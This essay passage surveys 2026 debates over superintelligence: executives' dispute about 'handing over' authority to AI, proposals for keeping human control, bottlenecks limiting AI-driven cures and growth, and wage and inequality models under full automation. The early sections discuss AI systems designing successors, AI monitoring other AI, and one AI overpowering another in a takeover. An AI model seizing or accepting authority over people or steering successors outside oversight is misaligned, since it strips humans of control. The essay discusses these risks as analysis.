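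Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the view a "silent consensus". He told Mills that it was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but that people "don't always think it's good". Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, has publicly disowned it. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a handoff. Nobody has published a proper count, and a useful one would have to distinguish what people expect from what they want.

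### The dispute of November 2026

By November the leaders of the largest AI companies were arguing about handover in public. In an interview that month, Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and said advocating for this was really important. Teslo's essay appeared on 11 November, and five days later the investor Bill Gurley urged everyone thinking about AI to learn the word "handoverism". Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, then wrote in an essay on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Anthropic's breakthrough on what Mills calls a "Holy Grail" mathematics problem had prompted the essay.

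Mills named Anthropic in her report for Axios on 25 November, though Altman and Wang did not in the remarks she quotes. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Mills also described an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that presented a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often called for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

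Amodei answered on X the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his post, in which he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also accused rival chief executives of offering slogans, and that Suleyman agreed with him.

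Amodei's denial drew doubts at once. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks on the subject. Mills had collected several of those remarks, which differ in how much political authority they would give to AI.

| What Amodei said AI might do | When | Work or political authority? |
|---|---|---|
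| Lead scientific research and give orders to human staff | 2024 | Work |
| Make decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" | February 2026 | Work, if people can take it back |
| Fight with fully autonomous weapons, if adversaries deploy them first | February 2026 | Depends on who commands them |
| Distribute income according to what AI systems think worth rewarding | 2024 | Political authority |

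Only the last is close to a handover. Amodei offered it as one of several possibilities, with the rules perhaps derived from human values. He has also said that people will often "want to stay in charge", even where AI would make better decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams, writing on 5 December, was not persuaded. He thinks a reader could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

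Even a supporter of handing power to AI could make Amodei's denial about free will, because they would say that people should choose the handover freely. His commitment to democratic processes is more informative, since it rules out a company handing over power on everyone's behalf. It is less clear whether he would object if a parliament voted to give AI lasting authority, though his words about self-determination suggest that he would. His denial also does not show what his employees believe.

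Castro reads Amodei's reply as distinguishing between letting machines govern people and letting them do more of people's work. Altman, who still wants an automated AI researcher, makes much the same distinction. It is hardest to maintain in AI research. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. An AI system that designs its successor also influences what the successor will value, so a company could give up a great deal of authority while thinking it was only delegating work. Amodei said that recursive self-improvement might need limits. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI research they have automated.

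The rivals also had their own reasons to speak up. According to Mills, some AI leaders privately fear that talk of giving up control feeds the public backlash against the industry. Anthropic was also ahead in the technology. Mowshowitz thinks Mills's phrase "top AI executives" largely stands for a line that OpenAI likes to spread. He also calls her framing uncharitable, since people already give AI some decision-making power every time they let it write code. These companies can easily make public statements against handover, so a decision to leave useful work to people when AI could do it faster would be better evidence of what they intend.

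### Is there a stable alternative?

Mowshowitz dislikes the idea of handing control to AI, but he doubts that the executives who reject it have a better plan, and he sums up their companies' position as "The Plan is No Plan". As far as he can tell, every alternative except not building superintelligence either involves something worse or would soon collapse.

The same competition that pushes companies and armies to delegate to AI might also end human control. Ministers who approved whatever their AI recommended could keep up with a faster rival, but their control would be only formal. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks organisations come to give more of themselves over to machines whatever their original goal, because the ones that do this succeed.

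The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed that people stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI, and by keeping aligned systems far enough ahead to stop misaligned ones from becoming strong enough to endanger the world. He accepts that the present course instead leads to a quick loss of control. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but points out that it needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce.

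The best answer to Mowshowitz is that his own solution, a ban on building superintelligence, has the same weakness. Governments that can't stop one another from delegating too much to superintelligence would also struggle to stop one another from building it. If they could agree not to build it, they could probably agree to slow down, which would make Barak's proposal much more practical. Mowshowitz could reply that a ban is easier to police than a limit on delegation. Inspectors can look for forbidden data centres, but they can't easily tell whether a minister made a decision herself or signed what her AI had drafted. Once superintelligence existed, the inspectors might also depend on it to do their job. A ban therefore has a real advantage, but the alternatives aren't hopeless.

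A handover might not be stable either. If the United States and China each gave authority to its own AI, the two systems could inherit the countries' rivalry. One system could end it by overpowering the other, but the people under the losing system would then be subject to a takeover they had never agreed to.

Human control is also worth keeping even if it will eventually fail, provided it fails slowly enough for people to learn from it. Bentham's Bulldog may be right that people won't be making the important decisions in the distant future, when AI will be overwhelmingly superior, but we can infer very little from that about the next thirty years. People who keep control for that long can still hand it over afterwards, with thirty years of evidence about how AI behaves, whereas people who hand it over now probably can't take it back.

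All of this requires somebody to slow the AI race, and people inside the companies may support that more than the companies' plans suggest. Teslo says some of the people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

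## Whether more intelligence would bring the promised cures and growth

People who want superintelligence soon and people who would let it govern both expect enormous benefits from it. The best-known estimate is Amodei's, that AI could bring a century of medical progress in ten years. Whether benefits that large are possible depends on bottlenecks, because AI can speed up thinking far more than it can speed up running a clinical trial, building a factory or passing a law.

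### Speeding up part of a job

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop. AI can do nine years of that work 100 times faster, but it can't shorten the remaining year, in which doctors observe patients taking the drug. The nine years shrink to 33 days, so development takes just under 1.1 years and is about nine times faster overall. If AI can speed up only half of the work, five years shrink to 18 days but the other five remain, so development is about twice as fast.

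In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*p*/*s* + 1 − *p*)

Extra intelligence soon stops making much difference. In the first example, an AI that worked 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would shrink the nine years to about three days, but the overall speed-up would rise only from 9.2 to 9.9, and no faster AI could bring it to ten. Halving the year of watching patients would help far more, making development 17 times faster even with the 100-fold AI. Anyone who expects a tenfold acceleration must therefore believe that the slow steps make up less than a tenth of the work, or that AI will find ways to shorten them.

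Laboratories can partly avoid this limit by running many projects at once. Ten times as many drugs could then reach patients each year, even if each took as long as before. AI might also pick better candidates, so that fewer trials fail. Neither helps when one experiment depends on the result of another, and trials also compete for a limited number of willing patients. But even a threefold acceleration would bring thirty years of medical progress in ten, which would save many people who would otherwise die before a cure arrived.

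### Weak links in the economy

The economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to whole economies. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his example that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy has kept growing at around 2% a year. Jones attributes this to "weak links" in production, tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. For example, the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and better engines would not have saved it.

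Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this idea into a model. It depends mainly on a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is one half, the model says that total output *Y* follows from the output of each task like this:

1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + 1/*Y*₃ + …

If AI makes the first task's output infinite, the first fraction disappears, but the other tasks still limit total output, as the slow years did in the drug example. When σ is 1 or more, no task is essential, and infinite output of one task makes total output infinite.

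Jones and Tonetti then ask how much a country would gain if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of national output, then output grows by this factor:

(1 / (1 − *s*)) to the power σ / (1 − σ)

The table applies their formula to three cases.

| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
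| Mental work, a third of output | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything, 95% of output | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so in their model even infinitely good mental work would make the country less than a fifth richer. The bottom row shows how much the result depends on that choice. Nobody can measure σ for tasks directly, though they cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for machines and workers as a whole. It is also hard to know whether a past figure would hold for a superintelligence, which might redesign a product to eliminate the slow task.

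AI would also take over more tasks over time. To model this, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate when machines began to do each one. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and they improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and they are right to be cautious, because that minimum falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 if automation really went at half the pace ChatGPT reported.

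### When growth would explode

Other economists think AI could make growth accelerate without limit. Suppose machines did every job, including making more machines. A country has machines worth two and a half years of its output and invests a fifth of its output in new ones. This adds 8% to its stock of machines each year, while 5% wear out, so the economy grows by 3%. If the machines become twice as productive, the same fifth of output adds 16%, and growth rises to 11%. If their productivity doubles again, growth rises to 27%. This doesn't happen today because there soon aren't enough people to work with the additional machines.

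Research could accelerate growth further. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping growth steady has required more and more researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, argue that AI could overcome this through two feedback loops. Advances in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. If the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth explodes. In their simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and within six years the model reaches a singularity, where output in the equations becomes infinite. A real economy would run into some other limit first.

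The results look wildly different, but the models differ mainly in what they assume about automation.

| Model | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Machines keep improving as they have across American business | Growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | All machines improve as fast as computers have | Growth nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 |
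| Jones and Tonetti, permanent weak links | People must always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere | Singularity within six years |

Jones accepts that growth could explode once machines can do every task. Davidson and his colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist, but find that they don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how soon AI will remove the bottlenecks.

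Small changes in the assumptions can also make a big difference. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a number called Φ measures how strongly higher output feeds back, through research and automation, into still higher output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Their slow case has a Φ of 0.95, which would eventually bring growth of 19% a year, though only after a very long time. At 0.90 the eventual rate would be 9%. The slow case therefore supports a forecast of slow growth for decades, but not forever.

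The dates are even less reliable. The fast case starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice what Americans were used to, so its explosion "before 2060" means one within about forty years of such automation beginning. Jones and Tonetti label their March draft preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, puts growth in 2040 at 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

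The evidence from 2026 supports Davidson's assumption of full automation in software research better than the assumption of 5% automation elsewhere. OpenAI's agents already finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them, so fully automating software research no longer looks far-fetched. The 5% is a small share, but it includes work in laboratories and factories, where progress depends on equipment as well as ideas.

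Growth is also a poor measure of the benefit from cures. If a cheap pill prevented Alzheimer's, families would spend less on nursing homes, and national output might hardly rise even though millions of people were much better off. Slow growth would therefore disappoint Altman more than Amodei, whose main promises are about health. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, since an attacker has to break only one link. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before it made people much richer.

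### Proofs, diagnoses and drugs

Mathematicians have seen the clearest change. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in July that Alpöge and Claude had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when one can reverse a calculation made with polynomials. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. Many able people had tried to solve both of these long-standing problems, so AI must be doing more than repeating what people already know.

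Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta called the atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. He may be right about the thinking involved, but the bomb also required enormous factories to produce uranium and plutonium, and no amount of intelligence would have produced them in a day. Mathematicians can prove a theorem without factories or experiments, and a computer can check the proof, which is why certifying Alpöge's proof took only a day.

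In medicine, AI has done best on problems that someone has already solved. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, whose results Suleyman cited in 2025, worked through simulated versions of very hard published cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It solved far more of them than doctors did, but the doctors in the study couldn't use the reference materials they would normally consult.

A simulated patient also can't forget a symptom or refuse a test, and the study measured correct answers, not whether patients lived longer. A correct diagnosis helps only if there is a treatment. Treatments often exist already, so better diagnosis could help people soon, but it wouldn't by itself produce the new cures that Amodei describes.

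Inventing treatments is harder. AI can already help with the early steps. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. A model might also propose thousands of new proteins meant to attach to a target in the body, as many drugs must, but most of them could fail.

Even if most protein designs fail, a laboratory that can test many at once needs only a few good ones, but it still has to make and test them all. Binding to the target is only an early step, because a protein that binds perfectly can still harm the patient, break down too quickly or do nothing for the disease.

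Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug it hopes will treat scarring of the lungs. The drug has completed a mid-stage trial in patients, but it still has to succeed in Phase 3, the large final test before a company applies for approval.

Suppose a drug like this would normally take ten years, with the last three and a half spent on the final trial and approval. If AI made all the earlier work instant, the whole process would be less than three times as fast. Doctors can't check the drug by computation alone, because they have to wait and see whether patients who take it do better than patients who don't. A smarter AI might design a better drug, and Amodei is right that a drug with a large effect would need a smaller trial. But if the disease gets worse slowly, even a trial of an excellent drug needs time to show a benefit.

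So the success in mathematics is strong evidence that AI can supply ideas, but much weaker evidence about how soon patients will benefit. It is most informative about other fields where computers can check results quickly, such as software and perhaps chip design. Rentosertib doesn't refute Amodei's timetable, because one drug that today's AI helped to find, tested under today's rules, can't show how fast medicine could go. That timetable requires much better drugs as well as faster trials, and little evidence of either has appeared in 2026.

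### How slowly people adopt new technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to use those products well. They argue that the last two take decades even if the first is very fast.

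Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. AI adoption also looked slower on closer inspection than in the headlines. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

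Dangerous mistakes slow adoption further. A tool from the medical software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was little help to doctors who hadn't yet noticed the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor also think societies will not, and should not, let AI developers quickly scale up experiments on people, such as tests of drugs or economic policies.

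Some of their claims have aged badly. They argued that tests exaggerate AI's abilities because the work that matters most is hard to measure, and they described AI's effect on real software engineering as modest. But Alpöge's use of AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis was research, not a test, and Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. They also expected AI to far outdo people in relatively few mental tasks. Research mathematics now looks like one of them, although they could reply that the proof came from a person using AI as a tool.

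Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption has held up better. An AI company using AI to write its own code is about the easiest case of adoption, so it is weak evidence of how soon a hospital or a ministry will change. Still, AI may spread faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Factory owners took decades to adopt electric motors partly because they had to work out how to use them, and a superintelligence could do much of that kind of planning itself. New companies could also build everything around AI from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor don't really consider whether superintelligence could speed up adoption, because they think the idea, as people usually describe it, is incoherent.

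Their point about experiments on people is right, and rentosertib illustrates it. An AI might make many experiments unnecessary by predicting their results, but somebody would have to check its predictions on patients before anyone trusted it with patients' lives.

### Robots and everyday tasks

Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, doubts that today's systems are close to general intelligence. After Wang wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving, LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny kind of superintelligence (Imperatrice, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, 2026). He also pointed to weaknesses in robotics and to routine tasks that children can do but machines can't (EconoTimes, *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future*, 2026). According to Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*,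 he believes that language models won't be enough and that AI needs "world models", which would learn how their surroundings work and predict the results of their own actions.

Some cars drive themselves, but their makers spent two decades building specialised systems. A general-purpose model did not learn to drive in a few months, as a teenager does. LeCun is therefore right that superintelligence has not arrived. His doubts about language models look weaker than they did a year ago, since a system that cannot load a dishwasher can evidently solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

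His remarks matter more for growth than for medicine. A brilliant AI biologist could tell human technicians what to do, so clumsy robots needn't prevent a cure. But Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting weak links include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If robots can't do such work, the need for people to do it will keep limiting how fast the economy grows, however good AI becomes at mathematics.

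Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, objects to the whole discussion. He told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term that does great harm when it dominates public debate. He prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon. That may be a better approach to today's AI, but it doesn't show how much a far more capable system could do.

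### Problems that are not puzzles

Some of the promised benefits depend on people agreeing. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for the forthcoming book *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, argues that problems such as poverty and climate change are hard partly because many people would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time, and such a solution may not exist. The chapter also argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so a system superb at one kind of thinking may lack the kind a problem requires.

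Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain in *AI as Social Technology* that people who write about AGI often treat it as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve the flaws of human institutions and leave only progress.

Suppose two towns share a river that is running dry. Both know they should take less water, but neither trusts the other to keep its word. A cleverer adviser could tell them little they don't already know, but she could help a great deal by inventing a cheap way to desalinate seawater, because then they would no longer need to agree. Similarly, very cheap clean energy would make climate change easier to deal with even if governments trusted one another no more than they do now. The draft chapter acknowledges that AI might find such a solution, but argues that it is a mistake to take large risks in the hope that it will.

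The chapter's doubts about whether superintelligence is possible look weaker after 2026, but its doubts about politics don't, because nothing AI did this year settled a dispute between people who wanted different things. Many conflicts are also over things nobody can make more of, such as a holy city or the right to rule, and new technology helps less with those. An AI could end the towns' quarrel by controlling the river and enforcing fair shares, but the towns would be giving up some of their power to decide in exchange for water.

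## Whether people would keep an income when machines do the work

Most people live on wages, so if machines did their work they could end up poor even in a fast-growing economy. Pay for work makes up about 60% of national income today, a fraction economists call the labour share. Many economists who study full automation expect this share to shrink towards zero. They disagree more about whether wages themselves would fall, and about what people would live on if they did.

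### Comparative advantage

In the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people could have well-paid work even if AI becomes better than people at every task. His reason is comparative advantage, which depends on what each worker gives up by doing a job. A venture capitalist who types faster than anyone he could hire will still employ a secretary, because typing would take time away from making deals.

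In Smith's example, which uses invented figures, an AI with a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Anyone who used the computing power for medicine would give up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the doctor keeps her job even though the AI is five times better at it.

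If AI can do a doctor's work, her wage depends on computing staying expensive. Suppose companies build so many chips that the computing needed to do the work of five doctors falls to $5 an hour. No hospital would then have a reason to pay a doctor more than $1 an hour.

The same limit applies to any work that a machine can fully replace. If one dollar of computing does what takes a person 100 hours, the wage for that work cannot stay above one cent an hour, because employers would switch to the machine. If a worker accepts 0.9 cents an hour, both sides still gain. Over 100 hours, her employer saves ten cents and she earns 90 cents she would not otherwise have had. But if a loaf of bread costs two dollars, she has to work about 222 hours to buy one. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) makes the same objection: comparative advantage means that both sides gain from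 trade, but the worker's gain may be too small to live on.

Scarce computing would change the result.

| Price of the computing that replaces 100 hours of work | Highest lasting wage |
|---|---|
| $1 | 1 cent an hour |
| $100 | $1 an hour |
| $2,000 | $20 an hour |
| $10,000 | $100 an hour |

Smith expects the price to stay high because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI. Chip rental prices provide some evidence for this. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, recorded in June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than three years earlier, although the world had far more computing power. But high rents also encourage companies to build more chips, so wages would stay high only if something kept limiting the supply, such as the rising cost of chip factories or a law.

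Smith now says he would favour laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy people need. His argument is therefore less optimistic than its title suggests. Amodei's point about the cost of dealing with people weakens it further, since an employer might not bother to hire someone who saves him only ten cents.

### What the wage would buy

A wage of one cent an hour might not mean poverty, because AI would also make many things cheaper. If bread took only labour and computing to make, its price would fall along with wages. In *We Won’t be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which only labour and computing are scarce. He assumes that some finite amount of computing can do any job, including a therapist's, and that the supply of computing grows without limit.

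He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality, which the economy can grow without. In his model machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may help. Some supplementary work stays entirely human because it isn't worth the computing. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output *Y* is:

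*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the supply of computing, *H* is the computing needed to replace every human worker, and *A* is the output per unit of computing. Before full automation, adding machines made each worker more valuable because the machines could not work without people, but in this equation they can. A worker earns the value of the computing she saves, and doubling *Q* does not raise her pay. The labour share is *H* / (*Q* + *H*), which falls towards zero as computing grows.

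Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. On those figures, eight billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power of those computers. If computing power doubled every year, the computers would match the brains in 16 to 23 years, and labour's share of income would then be one half. They would match the brains sooner if AI could do a person's work with less computing than a brain uses.

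Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before automation. If they earned less, some could leave the AI economy and produce things the old way. In *Discussion*, a response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider this much less certain. Restrepo compares full automation with a world that has no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from machines. The workers who left would also need land and minerals, and Restrepo concedes that they would have to compete with the AI economy for these resources.

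### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide human work into small tasks of varying complexity. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Automation raises wages at first, because machines let scarce workers produce more. Later it lowers them, as displaced workers crowd into the few remaining tasks. Investment in more machines pushes wages back up as long as those machines still need people. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for how automation and investment affect wages.

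| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise almost as fast as output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, but a long tail of hard ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

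With Korinek and Suh's published settings, wages in the two AGI scenarios collapse to 64% below their starting level, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. The same formula gives exactly this wage for an economy with no machines. Workers today earn more because machines have made the remaining human tasks valuable, and full automation removes that premium. Restrepo can therefore be right that workers would do no worse than before any automation, even if they lose nearly two thirds of what they earn now.

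Wages in the model fall by 64% only if technology doesn't otherwise improve. If AI research made everything about 2.8 times as productive, wages would return to their starting level. People who expect a century of progress in a decade would consider that a modest improvement.

Scarce natural resources would push wages down again. Barnett points out that companies can make more AI workers and machines, but not more land. Natural resources now earn about 5% of the world's income. If that share stayed the same, a thousandfold increase in workers (human and artificial) and machines would cut wages by about 30%. Better technology could easily make up for this at first, and Barnett thinks wages may rise for many years after AGI. But he argues that technology can't improve forever, whereas AI systems could keep multiplying and drive up the price of the land people need for food.

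Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic about resources. In their model, wages peak after about ten years, even with slow automation, if a fixed resource receives 10% of income.

Other economists doubt that machines will replace people so completely. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model so that physical work is harder to automate than mental work, and finds that people could keep a lasting share of income. This result holds only while robots remain expensive. Two economists discussing Restrepo's paper on Empiricrafting doubt that its long-run outcome is much of a guide to the next hundred years. One of them sees a 71% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI.

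Thompson and his colleagues think computing may grow too slowly for Restrepo's end state to arrive soon. They note that the performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Another of their reasons was that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, was only 16%, but that figure is out of date. Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that an OpenAI model reached 95.8% in November 2026.

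People may also keep paying for work done by humans. The economist Alex Imas, who works for Google DeepMind, told Patel about an experiment in which buyers offered much more for a unique art print if a person had made it. They offered much less for the human-made print when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies didn't affect their offers for the AI-made one. Imas thinks patients might pay for a human doctor to explain a diagnosis, even if AI did the rest of the job. Restrepo questions whether parents would refuse a better AI doctor for a sick child because it wasn't human.

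Such jobs could keep many people employed and still provide a shrinking share of income. The economist Philip Trammell illustrates this with a Mongolian centuries ago who tries to imagine a rich future. She might expect people to have all the horses and yogurt they wanted and to spend the rest of their money on singers. But people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny part of spending.

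### Who would own the machines

Falling wages need not make people poorer if they have other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to live far better, because income also comes from sources such as investments. A quarter of Americans now have no wealth or owe more than they own, though, and 42% held no shares in 2022.

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel say they think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich bought more equipment, each piece earned less and workers became more valuable. They think Piketty will probably be right once robots can use the hammers, because this correction will then stop.

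Suppose two brothers each inherit $1 million and their only income is the return on it. One reinvests 90% of his income and the other 50%. At a return of 5% a year, the first has less than twice as much as the second after thirty years. At 20%, which might be possible in an automated economy, the first has $143 million and the second $17 million. A third brother who inherited nothing and can't earn a wage has nothing to invest.

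Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel think full automation could raise the coefficient for income to about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been bringing in equipment that makes their workers more productive.

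Their forecast assumes full automation, no strong redistribution and no wars or other shocks that wipe out fortunes. If profitable things to build ran out, returns would fall and the rich might spend more, some of it on services provided by people. The forecast is therefore a good account of what could happen if governments did nothing, but it is less useful for predicting what governments will do.

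Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital that takes a larger share from the rich. They admit that it would slow growth by discouraging saving. Investors could also easily escape it unless countries acted together, because robot factories wouldn't need to be near skilled workers. At annual returns of 5%, investors who put all their new money into a low-tax country would need about a decade to have twice as much there as in a high-tax one, but at returns of 100% they would need at most a year.

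### What the labour market shows so far

AI can already do a good deal of paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model had reached 41.3%.

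That is an enormous change in thirteen months, but it doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of jobs, because the projects are self-contained and people can do them remotely. A freelance designer also has to find clients and work out what they want. A client whose AI fails on more than half of its projects still needs someone who can identify the failures.

Employment has changed much less. Imas told Patel in June that "you really have to squint" to see anything in a new analysis by Yale's Budget Lab, which tracks AI's effect on American jobs. The main hint of trouble was among young workers. Hiring of junior software developers was a little below its earlier trend, while demand for senior developers had, if anything, increased.

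Imas was speaking before the autumn's more capable models came out, and he complained that nobody properly tracks which jobs AI creates and destroys. Layoff figures also leave out graduates who are never hired. Even workers who find new jobs can be worse off. When telephone companies automated their switchboards between 1920 and 1940, most operators found other work, but at lower pay.

Students seem to expect AI to make computing jobs harder to find. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% this autumn, although total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years these programmes have lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students. The declines are evidence of what young people fear, and they may be reacting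 to headlines as much as to job offers. If they are wrong, those who still study the subject could be in great demand.

In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the economy is 32% bigger by 2030 than it would be without AI. Pay for mental work is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while pay for other work grows faster. The lower pay would be painful for an accountant with a mortgage, but it would be far from a collapse in income.

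The employment figures so far contradict claims that AI has already caused mass unemployment. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of superintelligence, because wages in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario also rise before they collapse. Steady employment in 2026 fits both the early stage of that scenario and a future where human work never loses its value.

### Who would pay, and for how long

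Replacing lost wages would be affordable if the economy grew enough. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving workers "a small sliver" of the extra output. If the economy became ten times as large, 6% of its output would equal all of today's wages. Growing that much would take 14 years at 18% a year. The early years would be the hardest, because if wages disappeared after only three years of such growth, replacing them would take more than a third of output.

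Patel worries about a period in which AI takes many jobs before creating much wealth. The government would have to decide whether a programmer who used to earn $200,000 should receive more than a cleaner who still works. Trammell thinks such a period is possible but unlikely, because AI good enough to replace so many people would also make the economy grow quickly. Imas is more afraid of a slow decline, because governments respond faster to an obvious emergency such as COVID.

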